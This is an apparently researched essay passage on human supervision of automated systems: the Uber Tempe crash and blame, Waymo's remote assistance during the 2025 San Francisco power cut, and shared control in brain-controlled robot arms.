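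Adding a second observer is a plausible remedy, but the Uber case does not show how well it works. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company identified 18 safety drivers who had broken its rule against using phones, dismissed nine and retrained the others. These figures do not separate the months with two people in the car from those with one. Before it resumed testing, Uber also changed its software, training and supervision, and limited the cars to 25 miles per hour on a one-mile loop. A better safety record would therefore not have shown which change was responsible. A second observer can also get bored, or assume that the first is paying attention.

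Reviews that Zhang and colleagues cite judged less than 7 seconds of warning too little for a fully distracted driver and 10 seconds enough. Liang's systematic review of takeover research, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), credits Zhang and colleagues with finding that more time leads to better takeovers. But Zhang and colleagues analyzed only how quickly drivers took over, and relied on an earlier review of eleven studies for how well they did so.

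In Tempe, even a warning at first detection would have come only 5.6 seconds before the impact. If Vasquez had responded in three seconds, as she had earlier that evening, she could still have stopped in time. But the software had not yet identified a danger, and an alarm for every unidentified object beside the road would have sounded constantly, which soon teaches drivers to ignore it. The Volvo system, which waited until it had detected a collision course, would have warned her 2.5 seconds before the impact, slightly less time than an average takeover requires. In Volvo's simulation, the car avoided Herzberg because it braked by itself. Bainbridge had already argued that failures lasting only a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the system if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

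### Who took the blame

The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to deal with their complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Two further factors were Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly because methamphetamine had impaired her judgment. The city had put signs on the central reservation directing pedestrians to the crosswalk, but it had also laid bricks there in a pattern that looked like a path. It replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash.

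Prosecutors decided in March 2019 that they had no basis to charge Uber with a crime. The company had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death, and it agreed to sell its self-driving division in December 2020. Vasquez lost her job when Uber closed its Tempe operation. In 2020 prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

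The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a position like Vasquez's a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, the nearest human takes the blame for an accident, despite having had little control over the system, and so protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish developed the idea from cases such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, after which public attention focused largely on the operators and pilots.

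Much of the Tempe case fits this argument. Vasquez had no say in the decisions to suppress braking, switch off the Volvo system or remove the second person. Uber gave her a task that people are known to do badly and hardly checked whether she was doing it. Yet she was the only one to receive a criminal sentence.

The opposing view is that a safety driver accepts responsibility for this situation. Uber employed Vasquez because its software was unfinished, and its training had prepared her for pedestrians crossing in unexpected places. On this view, the rarity of emergencies does not excuse inattention. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, who had to interpret confusing instruments, she needed only to look at the road and brake. The NTSB's estimate of 2 to 4 seconds suggests that this would probably have been enough.

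This view gives good reason to hold Vasquez responsible, because streaming a programme against company rules goes well beyond the gradual loss of attention that Mackworth measured. But it does not excuse Uber, because an employer that relies on constant attention has a duty to check that its employees are attentive, especially after catching 18 drivers with their phones. The Tempe case therefore has no responsibility gap, where nobody can fairly be blamed. Elish's argument applies to how the law divided the blame between Uber and Vasquez.

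### The Benavides verdict against Tesla

A jury divided responsibility differently in a case about Tesla's driver-assistance system Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to watch the road. 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese report based on the car-news site Electrek, describes the crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 100 km/h and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides León, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

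In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and ordered it to pay about 43 million dollars in compensation and 200 million in punitive damages. The argument that a supervisor accepts the duty with the job is weaker for McGee, an ordinary customer whom nobody had paid or trained to supervise a test car. But he was still the driver, and the jury assigned him the larger share of responsibility.

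Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Those states' attorneys general asked the court to overturn the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce the total from about $243 million to about $172 million. They argue that excessive damages discourage useful innovation. A manufacturers' association says the verdict punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*).

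Benavides's estate and Angulo reply that the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that Autopilot was defective and that McGee had been misled about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers adds that liability gives companies a reason to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). In November 2026 Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

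## Waymo's robotaxis: a few remote helpers for thousands of cars

Waymo's robotaxis have no safety driver who could lose concentration, as the one in Tempe did, and nobody monitors them continuously from a distance. In February 2026 the company, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had about 3,000 cars and about 70 people on duty worldwide to answer questions from the cars' software. This is enough on most days, but it was not during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when stopped cars held up buses, fire crews and an ambulance.

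### How a car gets help

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies how people remotely assist their driverless vehicles. The lorry company Aurora answered that its staff can give information or advice but cannot drive its lorries (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo's reply of 17 February describes a similar arrangement in more detail.

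1. The car's software meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle in its lane, and sends a request. It may do this even when it could confidently go on.
2. Waymo's system passes the request to a free agent who holds the certificate for that kind of question.
3. The agent reviews the situation and answers. Some requests are simple checks of whether the car is clean or empty, while others call for a path around an obstacle.
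4. Meanwhile the car goes on making its own driving decisions. According to Waymo, the software usually settles the question before the agent answers.
5. If an answer arrives in time, the software checks it against the car's surroundings and follows, delays or rejects it.
6. The agent returns to the pool and waits for the next request, which will probably come from a different car.

In one of Waymo's examples, an agent suggested a path that a cyclist was about to cross, and the car waited. Once the road was clear, the car reversed to make room, the agent suggested merging again, and the car merged. An exchange like this normally takes seconds. A signal takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an American centre, and 250 milliseconds to or from the Philippines, where about half the agents work. If the connection fails, the car should be able to drive on until it finds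 a place to pull over.

This is advisory control, with one exception. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained team in the United States can make it creep forward at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. Waymo told Markey that the team had never used this tool outside training.

Tesla, which has run a robotaxi service in Austin since June 2025, lets its remote staff drive. In its reply to Markey, Tesla describes this as a last resort. An operator can take over only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and can then drive it at up to 10. Tesla argues that this lets the operator move a badly placed car out of the way without waiting for someone to reach it. But delay matters much more to a remote driver than to an adviser. At 10 miles per hour a car travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds,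 so an operator with that much delay sees the car that far behind its actual position, and the command to brake then takes time to reach the car. A remote driver also has to stay with one car for the whole manoeuvre.

### What Markey's office found

The seven replies led to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, in March 2026. It has five main findings:

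- None of the companies would disclose how often its staff help the cars.
- Only Waymo uses remote staff outside the United States.
- Only Waymo has a substantial share of remote staff without an American driving licence. Its agents in the Philippines need a local one.
- Average delays range from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds one way, and no federal standard sets a limit. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.
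- All seven companies claim that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but a case involving a school bus casts doubt on this.

The concern about delays seems overstated for companies whose remote agents only give advice. Markey's office cites research suggesting that delays of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. When an agent needs several seconds to look at a scene and answer, another tenth of a second hardly matters. Companies' secrecy about how often cars request help is more serious, because outsiders need that number to work out how many agents a fleet needs. Waymo replied that the raw number is a poor measure of its software, since most requests resolve themselves, and that publishing it would help competitors.

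In the school-bus case, the NTSB found that a Waymo car had passed a bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. Markey's office wonders whether a slow connection or an agent's lack of an American licence played a part, but has no evidence for either. The case does show a weakness in the car's ability to reject advice. The car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, but when the software requests help because it cannot reliably identify something, it has much less information for checking the agent's answer.

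### The power cut of 20 December 2025

On that Saturday, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Drivers in California learn to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and then goes in turn. Waymo programs its cars to do the same, and according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But in some cases the software first sent an agent a request to confirm that the car could go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

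Waymo (2026) said in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the two state agencies that license robotaxis, that the cars stood still until an agent had dealt with such a request. In Sharma and Pursiainen's terms, these cars needed a person's approval, although Waymo describes its agents as advisers.

The city gave its own account two weeks later in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also submitted on behalf of the city's dispatchers, firefighters and police. Most of the times below come from the two filings. The mayor's message comes from Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

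| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic lights fail, without notable trouble for the cars |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car to let other units through |
| 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above their usual number |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out for 7th and Natoma Streets; a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
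| 5:32 p.m. | A fire breaks out near Grant Avenue; the city tells robotaxi companies to avoid the area, but a Waymo car blocks one of the fire units |
| 5:46 p.m. | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's chief executive about that car |
| 5:53 p.m. | A dispatcher who called Waymo about it is still on hold |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives more reports of stopped cars than at any other time that day |

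Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In at least 63 cases somebody had to come and move the car, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) summary of a public hearing on 2 March 2026. The summary also includes a figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which apparently counts stops, not cars.

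The number of stops exaggerates the problem somewhat. It includes cars that were waiting in ordinary traffic jams, and some of the cars that Waymo's staff collected were parked out of the way. But it does not show how long each stop lasted, and Waymo declined to say at the hearing. City records list a few individual delays, including 40 minutes for the ambulance and 41 minutes for a public transport vehicle.

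Dispatchers could do little except call Waymo's hotline for emergency crews. Between about 3 and 8 p.m. they called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, most of it on hold. One call took 53 minutes. On the same day they received about 40 per cent more emergency calls than usual. Waymo had already had a warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls during an emergency operation, 38 minutes in all, without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with that problem only after the mayor sent a text.

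Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. The sequence of events supports him. The software waited for confirmation as designed, but Waymo kept carrying passengers for almost an hour after the requests began to pile up. The power cut also knocked out mobile networks (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025), and a car without a connection cannot reach an agent. Waymo does not list lost connections among the causes of the stops.

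### Why seventy agents are usually enough

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports 70 agents and 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. If each request takes one minute, 70 agents can answer 4,200 an hour, or 1.4 per car.

Suppose the cars send 2,100 requests an hour on an ordinary day, half of what the 70 agents can handle. On average, 35 agents are then busy. This number varies by chance, typically by about 6, the square root of 35. All 70 would be busy only if it rose by about six times that much, which practically never happens as long as the requests are independent. When a car in Phoenix needs help with a delivery van, for example, a car in Miami is no more likely to need help. Because the cities share the same agents, a busy spell in one city is usually offset by a quieter one elsewhere.

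A power cut causes hundreds of cars to request help for the same reason, so the requests are no longer spread out over time. If all 829 cars had sent a request in the same minute, and all 70 agents had been free, the last car would have waited about 12 minutes. At a sustained 5,000 requests an hour, the backlog grows by 800 an hour, and after one hour a new request waits more than 11 minutes. By then the waiting cars are blocking traffic, which may stop other cars and lead to more requests. A commentary by Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam could require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if agents treat each car as a separate problem.

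These figures do not fully explain what happened in San Francisco. If the cars had crossed all 7,000 dark lights in the six hours before Waymo suspended service, they would have crossed about 1,200 an hour. Even if the software had requested help at every one, 20 agents taking a minute per request could have kept up. The requests must have taken much longer than a minute, arrived in a sharp peak, or gone to far fewer agents than the 70 Waymo reported two months later. Waymo could settle this, but at the March hearing it refused to disclose its ratio of remote staff to cars.

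### One person and many robots

Researchers call the number of robots that one person can manage the fan-out. In the early 2000s Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, proposed a simple formula for it:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work well without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to help it. While the first robot works alone, the person can help as many others as its neglect time allows. The added 1 counts the first robot.

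One agent can manage 43 cars with one-minute requests only if each car drives for 42 minutes between requests, which is the same 1.4 requests an hour as before. Suppose that in a power cut a car needs confirmation after 5 minutes and the agent takes 2 minutes to give it. The fan-out falls to 3.5 cars per agent, and 829 cars would need about 237 agents.

The formula assumes that robots need help one after another, with no gaps or overlaps. Mary Cummings, who studied people supervising several drones, therefore worked with colleagues to add waiting time to the interaction time. This includes the time a robot spends in the queue and the time a person takes to understand its situation. If a car can drive alone for 42 minutes and then needs one minute of help, the fan-out is 43. If the car also waits one minute for that help, the fan-out drops to 22.

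A person can manage many more robots if each order goes to a whole group. In field exercises for DARPA, the American military research agency, Julie Adams of Oregon State University and her colleagues measured the workload of a person commanding a swarm of more than 100 drones and ground vehicles. The commander assigned tasks to groups, and the vehicles worked out their own movements. The workload often crossed the researchers' threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commander completed the missions. The commander was trained, however, and the military site had no pedestrians or ambulances to keep clear of.

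Waymo made a similar change after the power cut. Its staff can now mark an area as having lost power, so that cars there need fewer confirmations at dark traffic lights. One human decision replaces hundreds, but a mistaken one would also affect every car in the area. Waymo has also set up an alarm for sudden increases in requests about dark lights so that it can react sooner.

Both measures should help in another power cut, but an earthquake would be harder to handle. It could knock out traffic lights, break the mobile network and block each street in a different way, so no single instruction would suit every car. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should now demand some proof that the companies can handle one.

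### Who can order a car to move

When a driverless car is in their way, San Francisco's firefighters first try to direct it with hand signals. If these fail, they speak to the company's staff through a microphone and loudspeaker on the outside of the car. If the staff cannot move the car remotely, they may release control to the crew, who then drive it away.

In terms of the five conditions, the crew knows what should happen and the car can do it, but the crew's command takes precedence only if the software recognises a gesture or a company employee answers. When hundreds of cars are waiting for the same company, the last resort may be slow to arrive, and it takes firefighters away from the fire. City records show that emergency crews moved at least four cars during the power cut, while Waymo knew of two. At the hearing, Waymo and the city agreed that the company relied too much on these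 crews.

Responses can also be slow outside emergencies. Since 2024, calls from the city's traffic management centre to Waymo about stalled cars have taken about 20 minutes on average, according to data the magazine Fast Company obtained from the centre for an investigation summarised in *Waymos Are a Huge Drain on Public Resources, Government Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026).

City officials have little formal power to change this. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who called the hearing, complained that "the city cannot regulate Waymo", according to The Voice of San Francisco. That power belongs to the state's Public Utilities Commission and Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The SFMTA has asked them to require every robotaxi company to write an emergency plan, consult local agencies about it and test it in joint exercises, with stricter requirements for larger fleets. The SFMTA also wants the number,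 length and location of stops to be public, since the city cannot plan around stopped cars without knowing where they tend to stop.

### When the software does not ask

Remote agents cannot help if the software fails to detect a problem. In spring 2026 several Waymo cars drove into closed construction zones on freeways. The company paused freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, because their software had failed to recognise construction zones and closed ramps, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Elliot Slade, a passenger in May, told CBS that he could see the construction signs and police lights as the car sped up.

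Waymo resumed freeway rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that an officer had to swerve in front of the car to slow it down. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways until the company shows that it has corrected the problem. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets.

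More agents would not necessarily have prevented these incidents. When the software mistakes a closed lane for an open one, nothing prompts it to send a request, and nobody is watching who could notice the error. Having agents only answer questions spares them long, uneventful monitoring, which people do badly, but it also makes human help depend on the software detecting when it is in difficulty.

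Flooded streets are a similar problem, and Waymo has started to keep its cars off the road to avoid them. It recalled nearly 4,000 cars in May after some drove onto flooded roads in Texas. In November 2026 several cars stalled in heavy rain in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the company halted its service there for a day. After several days of talks with the mayor, it paused service again at 4 a.m. on the Monday before Thanksgiving, before the next storms arrived (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*). Waymo can stop a whole fleet without an agent for each car, but this works best when a forecast leaves time to bring the cars back, and the power cut came without warning.

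### The crash record

Waymo's best argument is that its cars cause less harm than human drivers. In its letter to Markey, the company reports that over its first 127 million driverless miles its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. Potter notes that by November it was claiming 95 per cent fewer serious crashes and 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury. Both comparisons are Waymo's own. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) analyses federal data and finds that Waymo's crashes per million miles are falling. This is more independent evidence of improvement, but it does not compare the cars with human drivers.

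Some of the figures critics use are less informative. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous vehicle crashes in California by 19 November. But Waymo has by far the largest robotaxi service, and the count doesn't account for miles driven or who caused each crash. A CNN review, summarised by SFist (2026), collected hundreds of reports of cars entering construction zones, failing to yield to pedestrians or getting in the way of emergency crews. The review shows what kinds of mistakes these cars make, but not how often per mile.

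Crash statistics also omit much of what went wrong in San Francisco, such as an ambulance arriving 40 minutes late, even if the delay harms the patient. An average over millions of miles is also a poor measure of the risk that hundreds of cars will fail together because they are all waiting for the same 70 people before crossing a junction. Human drivers do not share this dependence, though they make more mistakes individually if Waymo's figures are right.

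Waymo's crash record can therefore be good and the city's complaints still justified. If Waymo's comparison is roughly correct, taking its cars off city streets would probably increase the number of serious injuries. California has banned them only from freeways, where the same failure kept recurring after Waymo's corrections. The emergency plans San Francisco wants would reduce the safety benefit only slightly, because they would not take any cars off the road on an ordinary day.

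## Robot arms controlled by brain signals

A brain-computer interface lets a person move a robot arm by imagining a movement of their own body. Waymo's agents only advise a car, which may reject their advice, but the user of a brain-controlled arm wants to command it directly. In practice, the interface picks up so little of what the user intends that a computer usually supplies part of the movement, which can make it hard to say whether the user or the computer moved the arm.

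### From electrode to movement

The system in *Reach and grasp by people with tetraplegia* (Hochberg, Bacher and colleagues, 2012) works as a loop:

1. Recording. A chip 4 millimetres square, with 96 electrodes, sits in the part of the brain that controls hand movements. It picks up electrical pulses from nearby neurons, and a computer counts them.
2. Decoding. One program turns the counts into an estimate of how fast, and in which direction, the user wants the hand to move. Another judges whether the user is trying to close it.
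3. Commanding. The arm's software works out how each joint must turn to move the hand in that way.
4. Watching. The user sees where the hand goes.
5. Correcting. If it goes the wrong way, the user imagines a different movement.

Decoding is possible because many neurons in this area fire fastest for movement in one preferred direction. A simple model of a neuron's firing rate f is

f = b₀ + b₁v₁ + b₂v₂ + b₃v₃

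where b₀ is its resting rate, the v's are the intended speeds in three directions, and the other b's describe the neuron's preference. Many different movements would produce the same rate in one neuron, but dozens of neurons with different preferences narrow them down. Hochberg and colleagues used between 13 and 50 channels at a time. Because the counts are noisy, their decoder started each new estimate from 96.5 per cent of the previous one and then corrected it with the latest counts. This steadies the arm, but a change of mind takes longer to reach it.

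The decoder first has to learn which movements each neuron fires most for. Because the participants could not move, they watched the arm make programmed movements and imagined controlling it. They then controlled it themselves while the computer reduced any deviation from the straight line to the target. The computer withdrew this help over several rounds. The procedure took about half an hour, and participants had to repeat it at every session.

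### Four participants, from 2012 to 2025

Hochberg and colleagues worked with a 58-year-old woman and a 65-year-old man who had been left unable to speak or use their arms and legs by strokes. The participants tried to grasp foam balls 6 centimetres wide on flexible supports, using a robot hand that opened only a little wider than the ball. The woman succeeded in 21 per cent of her attempts with one robot arm and 46 per cent with another, and the man succeeded in 62 per cent. A successful grasp typically took nine or ten seconds. A later review, *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation*, gives the woman's success rate as 47 per cent, which is the figure for her best session.

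The woman also used the arm to drink coffee through a straw, for the first time in more than 14 years. She lifted the bottle, drank and put it back in four of six attempts. The other two ended early because the arm was about to push the bottle off the table. The team had greatly simplified this task. She could steer the hand only across the tabletop, and each time the decoder detected an attempt to grasp, the arm carried out the next of four prepared actions, such as closing the hand and lifting the bottle, or tilting it towards her.

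In *High-performance neuroprosthetic control by an individual with tetraplegia*, Collinger, Wodlinger and colleagues (2013) describe a 52-year-old woman who used two chips to control seven quantities at once: three for the robot hand's position, three for its orientation and one for its grip. Lights and a computer voice indicated where to move the hand and how to turn or close it. In the last two weeks of a 13-week training programme, she succeeded in 91.6 per cent of trials without help from the computer, compared with about 6 per cent expected from random signals.

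At the start of the seven-dimensional training, when the computer was still helping, the participant succeeded in 76 per cent of trials, but random signals would have succeeded in 37 per cent with the same help. Any success rate under shared control needs such a comparison, because the computer's help accounts for some of the successes. Her skill carried over only partly to real objects. On nine everyday tasks, such as picking up blocks and tubes, she scored 15 to 17 points out of 27, and in the scored sessions she never poured from one glass into another and set the glass down.

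Like Hochberg's participants, she needed a new calibration every day. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, found a reason for this while working with a man who had been unable to move or speak since a stroke. The pattern of brain activity for each imagined movement kept its shape, but its location shifted slightly from day to day (UCSF, 2025). The team's decoder accounted for the shift and worked for seven months without adjustment, while earlier decoders had lasted a day or two.

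The man's sensors lay on the surface of his brain. After practising with a virtual arm, he needed only a few sessions with the real one to learn to pick up, turn and move blocks. He also opened a cabinet, took out a cup and held it up to a water dispenser. Months later he could still use the arm after a 15-minute tune-up. UCSF's announcement doesn't say how often he failed, so it is better evidence of how long control can last than of how reliable it is.

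### How many bits it takes to balance a stick

However good the decoder, only so much information reaches the machine each second. An unstable system needs a minimum. Suppose a controller knows the tilt of a balanced stick to within 1 millimetre. If the stick's unstable pole is p, this uncertainty grows by a factor of e^p in a second. Each bit of new information can at best halve it, so R bits per second reduce it by a factor of 2^R. To keep the uncertainty from growing, 2^R must be at least e^p, which means

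R ≥ p / ln 2

Control theorists call this the data-rate theorem. A 1-metre stick has a p of about 3.1 per second, so it needs at least 4.5 bits per second. A 10-centimetre stick needs at least about 14. A controller that also has to deal with gusts and measurement errors needs more.

Researchers measure the bit rate of a brain interface by having the user pick targets on a screen. *Chronically Stable, High‐Resolution Micro‐Electrocorticographic Brain‐Computer Interfaces for Real‐Time Motor Decoding* describes a participant with an implant on the brain's surface who reached at most 1.13 bits per second with 8 targets and 4.15 with 255. Picking one of 255 targets conveys about 8 bits, so the higher rate means a correct choice roughly every two seconds. Neuralink, whose electrodes go into the brain, reported 8 bits per second for its first user in 2024. A cap with electrodes on the scalp is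 much slower. In a study at the University of California, Los Angeles, a paralysed man wearing one took about 10 seconds to reach one of eight targets, or about 0.3 bits per second.

By these figures, the implant on the brain's surface falls just short of the minimum for the long stick, Neuralink's exceeds it, and none comes near the minimum for the short one. The comparison favors the interfaces, because a user picking targets can take a second or two over each choice and correct a cursor that drifts, while balancing a stick requires information about its tilt at every moment, with hardly any delay.

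Users therefore leave the fast part of the work to the machine. In Collinger's system, the computer converted the decoded velocities into joint commands every 20 milliseconds, and the user never thought about the robot's elbow. The arm's own motors held it up when she did nothing. An interface needs even less information from the user if she only picks an object. Choosing one of eight objects on a table takes 3 bits, and she can take ten seconds to choose because the objects stay in place and the arm stays up.

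### How a machine shares the command

The user and the computer can both influence the movement, in a range of arrangements between the user steering the hand all the way and only naming an object. A typical arrangement has three steps, which the computer repeats several times a second. For example, a table might have a cup on the left and a phone on the right.

The computer first estimates which object the user wants. Before the arm moves, it might assign equal probabilities to the cup and the phone. It then decodes a movement roughly towards the cup, which is four times as likely if she wants the cup as if she wants the phone. The probability that she wants the cup rises to 80 per cent. After a second such reading, the odds are 16 to 1, or 94 per cent.

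Next it blends two commands, the velocity decoded from the user and the velocity that would take the hand straight to the guessed goal:

command = (1 − α) × user's velocity + α × machine's velocity

Here α is the machine's share, between 0 and 1. Suppose the decoded velocity points 40 degrees to one side of the cup, and the machine's velocity is equally fast but points straight at it. With equal shares, the hand moves only 20 degrees off course.

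Finally, the computer adjusts α. A designer might make α rise with the computer's confidence, from 0 when both objects are equally likely to 0.8 when one is certain. In the example, α is about 0.5 after the first reading and 0.7 after the second.

The choice of α also determines whose command takes precedence. Suppose the user now changes her mind and steers towards the phone at 10 centimetres per second, while the machine steers towards the cup at the same speed. With α at 0.7, the hand keeps moving towards the cup at about 4 centimetres per second. She cannot override the machine and has to wait until its estimate of her target changes. If her new movement is as clear as her earlier ones, one reading brings the odds back to 4 to 1 and the hand practically stops. After one more reading, she has full control. If the decoder is noisy, this takes longer. If the designer caps α at one half,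 the user can always at least halt the arm by steering against it, but the machine gives her less help.

Collinger's team used this kind of blending early in training. The experimenters manually set the computer's share of control between 10 and 100 per cent, aiming to keep the participant's success rate between 60 and 80 per cent so that she stayed motivated. They applied the computer's share only to movements she was not supposed to be making at that moment. While she was turning the hand, for example, the computer helped hold it in place.

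### The UCLA assistant

In the UCLA study, the machine's help was permanent. Lee, Lee and colleagues tested three healthy people and one man with no movement in his legs, all wearing an electrode cap (*Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, preprint 2024, published 2025). The paralysed man steered left or right by trying to move his left or right leg, up by trying to move both, and down by keeping still.

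In the first task he moved a cursor to one of eight targets. The assistant, a neural network, used the cursor's path to estimate how likely each target was to be the goal. Each target then attracted the cursor with a force proportional to that probability. The man hit 4.3 times as many targets per minute with this help, according to the preprint; the abstract of the published version, which Lifeboat Foundation reproduces, gives 3.9. For the group as a whole, the cursor took about as long to touch the target with help as without it, but the median time to settle on the target fell from 4.7 seconds to almost nothing.

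The second task used a robot arm, four coloured blocks and four crosses. The user steered the hand over the table, and a camera and an image-recognition program located the blocks and crosses. Whenever the hand came within 2.54 centimetres of a block, the arm picked it up by itself, and it put the block down in the same way near a cross. Without the assistant, the user had to hold the hand still over the right spot to trigger each action. The supplement to *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), the published paper, gives the number of successful trials in which each person moved one block to one cross:

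| Participant | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed man | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| Healthy participant 1 | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Healthy participant 2 | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Healthy participant 3 | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

Press reports were more favourable. This Life Mag's *An AI Copilot Quadrupled the Performance of This Wearable Brain-Reading Device* (2025) says that the paralysed man succeeded 93 per cent of the time with the assistant. That figure is the share of blocks that ended up in the right place in a longer task, in which he moved all four blocks in a set order and could correct his mistakes. Each round took him about six and a half minutes. In the simpler task, where a wrong block ended the attempt, he still failed two times out of three.

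The assistant clearly helped everyone, and the paralysed man sometimes succeeded with it but never without it. But the sample is tiny, and it excludes two other people with spinal injuries, whom the team dropped after a day each because the cap did not pick up distinct enough signals from their attempted leg movements. The man who stayed was paralysed only from the waist down, so he would not need a robot arm in daily life.

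*An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation* (Zhang, Dossa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that relies even less on the brain signal, using it only to pick the action. The user selects an object by looking at it, and augmented-reality labels then offer actions such as "Place" and "Use". The user triggers one by imagining a movement, and the robot carries it out. Eighteen healthy people used the system to have the arm serve a drink, handle a drawer and operate an oven, and rated its usability as good. The next step is to test it with its intended users, some of whom cannot move their eyes reliably.

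### The feeling of being in control

Better performance does not guarantee that users feel more in control. Lee and colleagues warn that sharing control may reduce the user's autonomy, which could frustrate people and even make them perform worse. This Life Mag reports that Mark Cook of the University of Melbourne told Nature that researchers need to be careful about how much control they give the AI.

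Experiments with other machines support this concern. In a 2012 study by Dae-Jin Kim and colleagues, people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm through ordinary input devices. Those whose arm worked automatically needed less effort but were less satisfied than those who steered it themselves. In another 2012 study, Bruno Berberian and colleagues had people supervise a simulated aircraft at several levels of automation. People usually judge the interval between a deliberate action and its effect to be shorter than it is, and psychologists use this illusion as an indirect measure of the feeling of control. As the level of automation rose, the illusion weakened and participants reported feeling less control.

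Help from the machine can strengthen a brain-interface user's feeling of control. In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions* (2015), Nathan Evans and colleagues secretly altered the visual feedback participants received from their decoded brain activity. Participants felt less in control when the alteration made the result worse, but they could feel more in control when it corrected a badly controlled movement, even as the correction grew larger. An able-bodied person can feel where their arm is, but users of a brain interface rely mainly on the visible result, and they tend to feel they caused it if it is what they wanted.

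The feeling of control therefore probably depends less on how much the machine contributes than on whether it does what the user wants. The computer can produce most of a movement without bothering the user if it predicts the user's intention correctly, but the user notices wrong predictions at once. This is convenient for designers, but it makes the feeling poor evidence of who produced a movement, because a user may sincerely claim one that came almost entirely from the computer.

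### Whose act is it?

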